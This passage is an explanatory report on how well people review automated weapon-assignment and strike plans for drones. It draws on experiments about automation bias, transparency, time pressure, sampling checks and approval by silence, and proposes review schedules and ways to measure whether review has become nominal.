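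Unlike someone reviewing a plan for 20 drones, the students could also do their task without advice. In 20 practice missions before the main experiment, they chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time. With the Recommender, they chose correctly about 83 percent of the time using the basic display and about 86 percent using the fuller one. Practice may have improved their skills in the meantime, so the benefit of the advice is uncertain.

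### Skill and caution

Catching more bad plans can mean that a reviewer has become better at telling good from bad, or merely more inclined to refuse. Signal detection theory, which began with the problem of reading radar screens, separates the two. If $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then

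$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The number $d'$ measures how well the person tells right recommendations from wrong ones, and zero means they can't tell them apart. The number $c$ measures whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting, and it is negative when they lean towards accepting.

In the half of the experiment without confidence labels, $H$ rose from 0.85 to 0.91 with the fuller display, while $F$ fell only from 0.28 to 0.27. With these averages, the formulas give a rise in $d'$ from about 1.6 to 2.0 and a shift in $c$ from about −0.23 to −0.36. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculated the values person by person and found slightly higher ones for $d'$. The students became better judges but also more willing to agree, which offset most of the potential gain in catching errors. If their willingness to agree had stayed the same, the improvement in skill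 would have raised correct rejections to about 77 percent.

Leaning towards acceptance is not necessarily a mistake. When three recommendations in four are right, a person who is unsure should usually say yes. Suppose a share $p$ of the recommendations is right, and accepting a wrong one is $k$ times as bad as refusing a right one. The best leaning is then

$$c^* = -\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{p}{k(1-p)}$$

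With $k = 1$, which counts both mistakes equally, and $p = 0.75$, this gives about −0.68 for the basic display. The students, at −0.23, were more cautious than they should have been if their only goal was to get as many answers right as possible. The word "bias" can be misleading here, because a reviewer who made fewer mistakes overall would have let more bad recommendations through than the students did.

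The consequences are more serious with a better tool. In the Air Force's third DASH trial, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. The table shows what a reviewer with the students' higher level of skill, a $d'$ of about 1.95, should do with such a tool:

| How bad it is to approve a bad plan, compared with refusing a good one | Bad plans refused | Good plans refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 21% | 0.3% |
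| Ten times as bad | 65% | 6% |

A reviewer whose superiors count every mistake equally would be right to approve about four bad plans in five. Someone has to tell reviewers how much worse a bad strike is than a delayed one, or they will settle the matter for themselves. (The calculation assumes that the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, which real evidence may not do.)

The students refused 9 percent of correct recommendations even with the fuller display. If a reviewer refused this tool's plans at the students' rates, replaced them with their own, and planned no better than the people in that trial, the share of viable plans would fall from 97 percent to about 93 or 94 percent.

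People adjust to how reliable advice seems. Half of the students in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment also saw a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the Recommender was right 90 percent of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. The students refused 74 percent of the wrong recommendations with the lower label and 64 percent of those with the higher one. Overall, they did no better or worse than students who saw no labels, because their greater caution in missions with the lower label offset their greater trust in missions with the higher one.

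A label such as "proved optimal" could have the same effect, making a reviewer less likely to question whether T1 is a decoy, even if the label is accurate about the solver's calculation. No experiment here tested that label, but it is a stronger claim than "highly confident."

The students rated their trust in the system at only 2.3 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, but still leaned towards agreeing with it. So asking operators whether they trust a system will not show how often they approve its errors.

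### The dispute over transparency

Researchers call a display that explains a recommendation *transparent*. Many use a three-level scheme in which the display gives the system's aims and proposed action, then its reasoning, and finally the expected results and their uncertainty. Most agree that such displays help people use advice, but the evidence is mixed on whether they help people catch more errors.

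The case for transparency is fairly broad. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis of many experiments by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence is compatible with greater accuracy, because relying more on advice that is usually right makes people more accurate on average.

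The strongest contrary result comes from Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles. As Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe it, more transparency made people reject wrong advice less often, lean more towards agreeing, and get worse at telling right advice from wrong. The last finding matters most, because if people had only leaned more towards agreeing, they would at least have accepted more of the good advice too.

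Display design may be one reason for the conflict. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, note that some earlier experiments with unmanned vehicles used complicated graphics or text, which may have given people too much to process. Their own display used simple symbols, and people decided faster with the full version than with one that left out how the system had reached its scores. So the amount of information may matter less than how quickly someone can read it.

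Extra information can also be hard to interpret. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while a program recommended route changes. Giving a reason for the change, such as dense fog ahead, made people less complacent and improved their choices when they knew little about the alternative route. But adding the age of the report, such as one hour, removed the benefit, possibly because participants didn't know whether an hour-old report of fog was still accurate.

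That finding complicates one possible lesson from the Minab school strike, to show reviewers the age of the evidence. Seven-year-old imagery should raise doubts more readily than an hour-old fog report, but reviewers can't tell from age alone what could have changed or how old is too old for a particular kind of target.

Another possible reason is that people rely on the system's explanation instead of checking the facts. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that more transparency reduced decision time and how often people verified the advice. A clear account of why A should go to T2 may make reviewers feel they have checked the assignment, even though the account comes from the same model as the plan and repeats its errors.

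The reliability of the advice also seems to matter. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more transparency helped people refuse wrong advice when the system was less reliable, but it did not prevent them from accepting errors when the system was highly reliable. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft say people may not have examined the information closely enough because they expected the advice to be right. If so, better explanations might not help people catch the last few errors of a very good solver.

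Loft and colleagues found that participants checked more often on high-risk missions and were better at refusing wrong advice. But telling people to be careful may not be enough. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system told people to take their time and check the display when their trust did not match the system's reliability. These prompts did not make people use the advice more accurately, but a more transparent display did.

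Letting people choose how much explanation they see does not seem to help either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found no gain in accuracy over a fixed setting. A reviewer who does not suspect a fault has little reason to ask for the details that would expose it.

Most of these experiments used students, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including ship navigation and nuclear control rooms, have generally also found that transparency improves performance. The evidence supports showing reviewers the solver's reasoning, mainly because they will refuse fewer good plans and decide faster, but it doesn't support relying on the explanation to make them refuse more bad ones.

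### Information without a recommendation

If recommendations make people less critical, a system could instead give them the analysis and let them decide. Gegoff and colleagues tested this with 142 students, who each made a similar choice between two vehicles in 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Some students also saw the system's calculations, in more or less detail, and had to say after each mission whether those calculations were accurate.

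The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time. Students chose the correct vehicle on 89 percent of missions with them and 85 percent without them. The system's calculations improved students' choices only when shown with a recommendation. Without one, the calculations just made students slower.

Recommendations slightly weakened students' checking of information. Students correctly judged whether the calculations were accurate on 93 percent of missions with recommendations and 94 percent without. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is smaller than the benefit of the recommendations, which improved the final choice on about four missions in a hundred.

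The students' high scores also depended on being asked whether the information was accurate. They knew the question was coming, and they learned after every mission whether they had been right. A reviewer isn't prompted to check for false information and may not find out for months, if ever, that a plan was bad. A recommendation could distract reviewers from false information about as little as it distracted the students, or far more.

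The students had up to 60 seconds per mission, but their correct decisions took an average of 16 seconds with a recommendation and 17 seconds without one. They may not have needed longer for such a small task. Still, giving reviewers a full minute does not ensure that they will spend it checking.

Withholding the recommendation is not realistic for large assignment problems. The students could compare two vehicles themselves, but a reviewer given only the table of probabilities for 20 drones and 10 targets would have to build a plan from scratch.

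### Where people improve on the software

People can still contribute to planning even if they catch few bad plans. In 2012, Mary Cummings and colleagues reported an experiment in which operators guided a team of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and destroyed targets, while the vehicles' own software divided the tasks. Human guidance improved the team's performance by up to 50 percent, but brought no significant gain on tasks that needed quick and precise calculation.

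Dividing weapons among targets is largely a task of that second kind. Nobody can see that swapping two drones would improve Plan 1 without doing the calculations. People are more likely to help by deciding where to search and what matters today, or by noticing when a target no longer looks right.

People can be very good at some hard optimization problems. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. It is hard for computers in the worst case, but the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod reported in 1996 that people who see 10 or 20 points on a page often draw a tour close to the shortest.

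In a picture of a tour, a person can see at a glance whether two legs cross. A crossing proves that a shorter tour exists, because reconnecting the four points without the crossing always shortens the tour.

The same trick works for some assignments. If each drone goes to one target and the aim is to minimize total distance, two crossing flight paths show that the drones should swap targets. But surviving value doesn't depend on straight lines on a map. Drone B's 0.2 against T3 might come from its warhead, and the map would look the same if the figure were 0.9. The map also doesn't show that B adds little at T1 when A attacks it too.

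A map could therefore give a reviewer false confidence. Plan 1 might be the worse plan but have short, tidy flight paths, while Plan 2's paths cross in the middle. A reviewer who is good at judging routes would then prefer Plan 1.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments put a fault into a plan with dozens of pairings and counted how many reviewers found it, and possibly no published experiment has. It would be unwise to assume that reviewers catch 72 percent of bad assignment plans, because that figure comes from a choice between two vehicles, where tossing a coin would reject half of the wrong recommendations.

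How often people catch a bad plan probably depends a great deal on the fault. In Clare's experiment, all ten operators with the fixed planner cancelled the strikes it proposed when the rules forbade all strikes. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's students failed to notice a missing condition on one route more than a quarter of the time. A reviewer without a second plan or a lower bound might do little better than guess when an assignment plan obeys every rule but leaves far too much target value intact. Trained officers could beat students on faults that call for military knowledge, such as an infrared weapon under cloud, but there is no reason to expect them to be much better at multiplying probabilities.

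A useful experiment would plant each kind of fault in some of the plans: a decoy assigned as a target, a route that breaks a rule, too little coverage of an important target, and an assignment that a solver can prove is far from the best. It would measure how many bad plans people catch and how many good ones they reject, with ten seconds to review each plan and with several minutes.

The hardest part would be making bad plans as rare as they are with a good tool. If 3 percent of plans are bad, researchers need more than 3,300 reviews to see how people handle 100 bad ones. At ten seconds per review, that takes over nine hours, which could be divided among many people. Raising the share of bad plans to 25 percent saves most of that time, but it also gives participants much more reason for suspicion than a real operator would have.

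## Fitting the checks into the time available

Few reviewers will have time for every check. How many they can complete in an hour or a minute depends largely on what programs and other people have finished before the plan arrives.

Operators can run the checks in a different order from the logical one. Confirming the targets takes longest, but it doesn't depend on which drone goes where, so analysts can start it before the solver runs. Once the solver produces a plan, the checking program should go through it first, because that takes only seconds and keeps people from reading a plan that breaks a rule. The search for a better plan should come near the end, because any change to an input makes its result out of date.

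| Check | Who or what does it | Result that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| Each target is what its record says | Intelligence analyst | Evidence that is missing, too old for that kind of target, or in conflict with another source |
| Values and objective match the orders | Commander or staff officer | A priority in the orders that the numbers don't reflect |
| The plan obeys the written rules | Checking program | Any broken rule |
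| The model leaves out nothing important | Reviewer, with someone who knows the weapons | A missing factor that would change a pairing, such as cloud |
| Important targets are covered | Checking program, then reviewer | A missed coverage floor that the commander hasn't waived |
| No clearly better plan exists | Second solver, or a program that checks a certificate | A feasible plan that is better by more than an agreed margin |
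| Civilian harm is acceptable | Commander, with a legal adviser | Excessive expected harm, or a practicable plan with less harm and a similar advantage |

Without an agreed margin, staff could hold up a strike for a trivial improvement. Suppose the commander sets the margin at 0.5 points in the four-drone example. If the screen shows Plan 1, which leaves 7.4, and the second solver finds Plan 2, which leaves 4.8, approval stops. If the screen instead showed a plan that leaves 4.96, it would be approved. The commander should set the margin before seeing any plan, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the plan on the screen.

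If staff stop approval because they doubt a target, they can take it off the list and have a new plan within seconds, but the new plan also has to go through the checking program.

### A plan reviewed over an hour

Suppose the plan sends 20 drones to 10 targets, and two analysts each need about six minutes per target. A workable hour might look like this:

| Minutes | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The checking program tests the rules and recalculates the surviving value. The second solver starts. |
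| 0–30 | Each analyst compares new evidence with the record for five targets. |
| 0–5 | The reviewer sketches a plan for the top few targets before opening the solver's. |
| 5–30 | The reviewer and a staff officer compare the values with the orders, look for factors missing from the model, and question the inputs that could change the plan most. |
| 30–35 | The solver runs again with any corrections, and the checking program tests the result. |
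| 35–45 | The reviewer reads the coverage table and compares the plan with a few alternatives, including one that is safer for civilians. |
| 45–57 | The commander and the legal adviser weigh the alternatives and decide. |
| 57–60 | A program confirms that the plan going to the drones is the one the commander approved. |

Approval then means that a person has looked at recent evidence for every target and the commander has seen the drawbacks of the main alternatives. These checks won't catch anything the evidence doesn't show, or a probability that is wrong because nobody has tested the drone under jamming. If one of the sites is so complicated that an analyst needs three hours to check it, it should come off the list until the analyst has finished.

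### A plan reviewed in a minute

A one-minute review is plausible, since US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck a target every 86 seconds on the first day of the war on Iran. For the same 20 drones and 10 targets, a minute allows six seconds per target, enough to read a name and perhaps a date, so the reviewer has to skip most of the list.

| Seconds | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Programs test the rules, the coverage floors and the margin, and send back any plan that fails. |
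| 5–25 | The reviewer looks at the latest picture of the target where a mistake would do most harm. |
| 25–45 | The reviewer reads the two or three rows of the coverage table closest to their floors. |
| 45–55 | The reviewer considers whether anything they know about the day rules the plan out. |
| 55–60 | The reviewer approves or refuses. No answer counts as a refusal. |

A one-minute plan leaves no time for a fresh look at the other nine targets, a discussion of values, tests of sensitive inputs, or a comparison with plans that endanger fewer civilians. Staff have to do that work beforehand. Analysts check the target list, the commander sets the values and floors, and the legal adviser turns concerns into constraints, such as one that keeps large warheads away from housing. The software should exclude from one-minute plans any target that no analyst has checked recently.

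A quick approval covers much less than one given after an hour of review. It means only that the programs found no fault, one of the ten targets looked right, and the reviewer knew of no reason to stop. The record should list those checks and give the time of the last look at each target. Otherwise an investigator might later take a single click as proof that somebody had confirmed all ten.

In either schedule, the plan must not change while people are checking it. In an experiment with a simulated network of unmanned vehicles, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that rapid replanning could raise operators' workload and worsen the whole system's performance (*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*). A sensible rule would be to freeze the plan during review and interrupt the review only if the plan has become infeasible or a new version beats it by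 more than the agreed margin. The display could then mark the changed pairings.

### What people lose when they hurry

People do worse at a review when they have less time, though no experiment has measured how much worse for an assignment plan. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommended unmanned vehicle. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. A display that explained the recommendation generally helped but did not make up for the lost time.

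Time pressure may also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent under low time pressure to 83.7 percent under high time pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the false alarm rate rose by only 4.0. If people reviewing plans behave similarly, a shorter deadline will mostly lead them to approve more bad plans, and a commander who watches only for unnecessary rejections may not notice.

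People also feel slightly less responsible when they have less time. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators who decided whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had four. It was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues connect the effect of haste with over-reliance on the machine, but they report that time and advice affected felt responsibility, not how often people attacked. A 2.5-point drop on that scale is weak evidence that people were deferring to the software.

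### How many pairings to check

A program can test every pairing against the written rules, but some faults need a human eye, such as a photograph that doesn't match its description. If time is short, the reviewer can check a sample. Suppose a plan has $N$ pairings, $K$ of them are bad, and the reviewer checks $n$ at random. The chance of missing all the bad ones is the number of samples that contain none of them, divided by the number of all possible samples:

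$$P(\text{miss all}) = \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If 5 of 100 pairings are bad, checking 10 at random misses all of them 58 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes 45 checks, or 15 minutes at 20 seconds each. If only one pairing is bad, the same chance of finding it takes 95 checks and almost 32 minutes, so the reviewer might as well check all 100.

Ten clean checks rule out only plans with 25 or more bad pairings, at the same 95 percent level. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every bad pairing they look at. A reviewer who recognizes only 70 percent will find at least one bad pairing in the 45 checks about 85 percent of the time.

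Spot checks are most useful as grounds for rejecting a whole list. If one of the first ten target records turns out to be seven years old, the reviewer should assume that others are too and send the whole list back, because correcting that record and approving the rest would probably leave other old records in place. Spot checks are nearly useless against a plan like Plan 1, where each pairing looks sensible and the fault lies in the combination.

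### Where to aim them

Random checks are as likely to pick a drone sent to an empty field as one sent to a building in a town. It usually makes more sense to start with the pairings where an error would do most harm, or where a small error in an input would change the plan. These pairings may also be more likely to contain errors, for example if their targets are mobile or the evidence on them is old.

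Suppose the software flags 20 of the 100 pairings, and the reviewer has time for ten checks. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of five bad pairings.

| Where the bad pairings are | Ten at random | Ten flagged | Eight flagged, two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four flagged, one not | 42% | 96% | 90% |
| Spread without regard to the flags | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| None flagged | 42% | 0% | 12% |

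Aimed checks do much better than random ones if the flags are roughly right. If the flags are unrelated to where the errors are, aimed checks find errors just as often as random ones, and the errors they find may still matter more. Aimed checks fail when errors lie where nobody expects them. A list ranked by the model's sensitivity to its own numbers would not flag a school that is recorded in the database, with high confidence, as a naval facility. An enemy who learns the rule for choosing checks can also put decoys where reviewers rarely look.

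For that reason, it is worth making a couple of checks outside the flagged group. They seldom catch a problem in any one plan, but over hundreds of plans they show whether the flags are still reliable.

The software should probably choose which pairings the operator checks, because people don't reliably choose the ones that matter. In one of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, 73 students could ask for a fuller explanation of each recommendation. They did so on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but a dangerous pairing can look easy. Loft and colleagues' participants did check more when the risk was higher, even though each check cost them money.

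### Sketching a plan first

In the hour-long schedule, the reviewer sketches a plan before opening the solver's. The closest experiment comes from Mälardalen University in Sweden. For *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri E., Miloradović and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to plan six missions for underwater vehicles. The volunteers had four to ten minutes per mission to divide 10 to 32 tasks among two to four vehicles and choose the order of the tasks. They planned three missions from scratch and tried to improve an existing plan for the other three.

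The solver was a genetic algorithm, a heuristic that makes random changes to a set of plans and keeps the better ones. It ran once from each human plan and, for comparison, the same number of times without one. Starting from human plans gave significantly better results in three of the four medium and large missions but made no difference in the two small ones. In the medium-sized replanning mission, the median cost was about 9 percent lower with human plans (49,000, compared with 54,000 without them). Some of the best results came from human plans that broke the rules.

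The experiment measured the travel time of plans and did not test whether sketching helps people catch a bad one. The task also suited people, because plans were judged on travel time and the routes were visible on a map. Ameri E. and colleagues think that a solver with more computing time might do just as well alone. A human starting point helps an exact solver for the assignment problem even less, since the solver will find the best plan anyway.

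A sketch could still help a reviewer form an opinion before seeing the recommendation. The airline pilots who drew their own routes looked harder at the storm than those who asked the computer for one. But closer scrutiny does not guarantee a better decision. Students in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment seemed to scrutinize information more closely without a recommendation, yet they decided faster and more accurately with one.

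In the running example, the reviewer would probably sketch Plan 1, which differs from the solver's plan on where A should go. That difference is a good place to start asking questions. The reviewer may prefer their own sketch because it is theirs, so they should use it to find questions and compare the plans' scores to decide which leaves less standing.

Four minutes is too long when the whole review lasts one minute. A reviewer with so little time could at most predict, before the plan appears, which target will get the most drones.

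### Displays built for checking

In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga set out principles for the similar choice of which of several Navy aircraft should intercept an unknown intruder. They interviewed four former Navy specialists and collected 14 factors that affect the choice, then reduced them to four for the software to score: range, weapons, fuel and tanker availability.

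In their design, the display should warn when the advice is likely to be worse than usual, for instance because a sensor is down or the program was not designed for this region. It should also let people check at different depths, from a glance at the top choice to the data behind each score. A notes field holds information the software leaves out, such as "Inexperienced pilot". Operators could also use it to record that drone A has an infrared sensor and that there is cloud over T2.

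The team compared four layouts, which showed the scores in a table or a diagram, either on the map or beside it. A table on the map did best, with four favourable ratings and no unfavourable ones, but the designers gave those ratings themselves and left user tests for later. The principles are reasonable, but the paper contains no evidence that they help anyone catch an error.

The display also ranks aircraft for one intruder at a time. For an assignment plan, it would need a column for the effect on everything else. One way to calculate it is to forbid each pairing in turn and solve again:

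| Pairing in Plan 2 | Best surviving value without it | Cost of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| A to T2 | 6.36 | 1.56 |
| B to T1 | 6.36 | 1.56 |
| C to T3 | 6.90 | 2.10 |
| D to T1 | 4.96 | 0.16 |

A reviewer with a vague worry about D can act on it with almost no loss to the plan, while a worry about C is worth a phone call first. For 20 drones, the check takes 20 extra runs, which is practical even in a short review. It shows how much worse the plan would get if the reviewer acted on a doubt, but not which pairing is likely to be wrong.

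More help can also make things worse, as happened in an experiment that also tested approval by silence.

### Approval by silence

A system can save time by acting unless someone objects. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested this at MIT with 12 people, nine of them Air Force officers or members of an officer training corps. Each supervised four simulated aircraft through two half-hour missions with 19 initial targets. One mission had seven events that required replanning, such as new threats, and the other had 13.

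Three people used each of four versions. The first showed the schedule as a table and the second as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggested which strikes to delay. In all three, the operator gave the orders to arm and fire. In the fourth, the computer gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action.

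The fourth version performed best overall, but it was clearly better only than the third, and only in the busier mission. People using the third version had responded to its warnings by rearranging the whole schedule, and they lost track of what the aircraft were doing. Tools for reworking the plan could have the same effect in a one-minute review.

The participants also made eight wrong strikes. Mitchell and colleagues call the targets friendly in their summary, but in the simulation they were targets that headquarters had withdrawn from the orders by message. People with the silent version made more wrong strikes than those with the two middle versions, but those with the plain table made the most. With three people per version, none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment is a reason for caution about silence, but it doesn't show that silence leads to more wrong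 strikes than requiring an order to fire.

Operators with the silent version correctly cancelled an action 13 times but used the veto box for only five of these. More often, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, although that took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators saw changing the plan as their own job and firing as the computer's. If that is right, a veto box does little to make operators feel responsible for stopping a strike.

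If a reviewer doesn't get to a plan in time, whether it should go ahead anyway depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If 97 percent of plans are good, letting it go ahead is the better bet unless carrying out a bad plan is more than about 32 times as harmful as dropping a good one (0.97 ÷ 0.03). If 70 percent are good, the threshold is only about 2.3 times. A commander could reasonably let interceptors fire at incoming missiles without a reviewer's approval. A strike on a building should wait for approval, because a wrong decision can kill a hundred people and the building will still be there in ten minutes.

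### When review has become nominal

Even a perfect reviewer will sometimes approve many plans in a row, so an unbroken run of approvals is not always a sign that the review is nominal. If 97 percent of plans are good, a perfect reviewer would approve 50 in a row about 22 percent of the time. They would approve 100 in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so a run that long deserves a closer look.

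Timing is a better sign of whether reviewers are checking the plans. A reviewer who approves a list of 100 pairings in six seconds hasn't read it. It is also suspicious if large and small plans take equally long to review, or if approvals bunch just before the deadline. Another bad sign is when a reviewer rejects a plan but nobody changes the model, because the same fault will probably come back. Unopened details are weaker evidence. In two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the option to open details did not improve accuracy, and 33 of 161 students never used it.

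The direct way to measure a review is to plant plans with known faults and count how many people reject them. A training officer could take last week's plans and replace a current photograph with an outdated one, or swap two drones' assignments so that the plan leaves far too much target value intact. Plans that break range limits are less useful because the checking program should remove them before a person sees them, so they test the program instead of the reviewer.

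Estimating a reviewer's catch rate takes a fairly large number of planted faults. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. With one planted plan in every 50, reaching 20 takes 1,000 reviews, or almost 17 hours at a minute each. Pooling results across a whole unit produces enough data sooner, and it also shifts attention from individual reviewers to the time and displays they work with. If the unit catches most planted decoys when it has an hour per plan and hardly any when it has a minute, the commander learns that a one-minute approval gives little assurance that a plan is free of decoys.

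Planted plans belong in exercises or on a separate training system. In live operations, reviewing them takes time away from real plans, and a reviewer who approves one must not be able to launch anything. Reviewers should learn the result straight away, since in real operations they may never find out that they approved a bad plan.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also carries risks. A launcher can drive away while an analyst studies its photograph, and its next missile may kill people whom a faster strike would have saved.

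The running example shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose T1 may be a decoy, but if it is a real launcher, it has a 2 percent chance of leaving in any given minute. If a check shows that T1 is a decoy, the force can send its drones elsewhere and save 1.04 points. If the launcher is real and leaves during the check, the force loses 7.76 points compared with striking at once, even after redirecting the drones. With these numbers, a one-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of a decoy is above about 13 percent. A ten-minute check is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 58 percent, so a commander who cared only about target value would usually skip it.

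The calculation includes only wasted drones and lost opportunities, so it can't justify skipping the check if T1 might be full of civilians. It also applies only to targets that can leave. A building can't, so a ten-minute check does little harm unless the building is being used for an attack at that moment.

Software already frees some of the time needed for review. In the Air Force's third DASH trial, it saved about 18 minutes per course of action, so a force could spend ten minutes reviewing each one and still finish about eight minutes sooner.

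Cutting the review may also save less time than it seems to. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, 63 to 72 percent of the time aircraft spent waiting was due to operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them. Working out and giving instructions accounted for much less. Alerting the right person with an alarm when a plan arrives might save more time than removing a check.

None of this helps a ship with a missile 40 seconds away. The commander and staff have to do their review before the attack, when they can test the software and set the limits within which it may fire.
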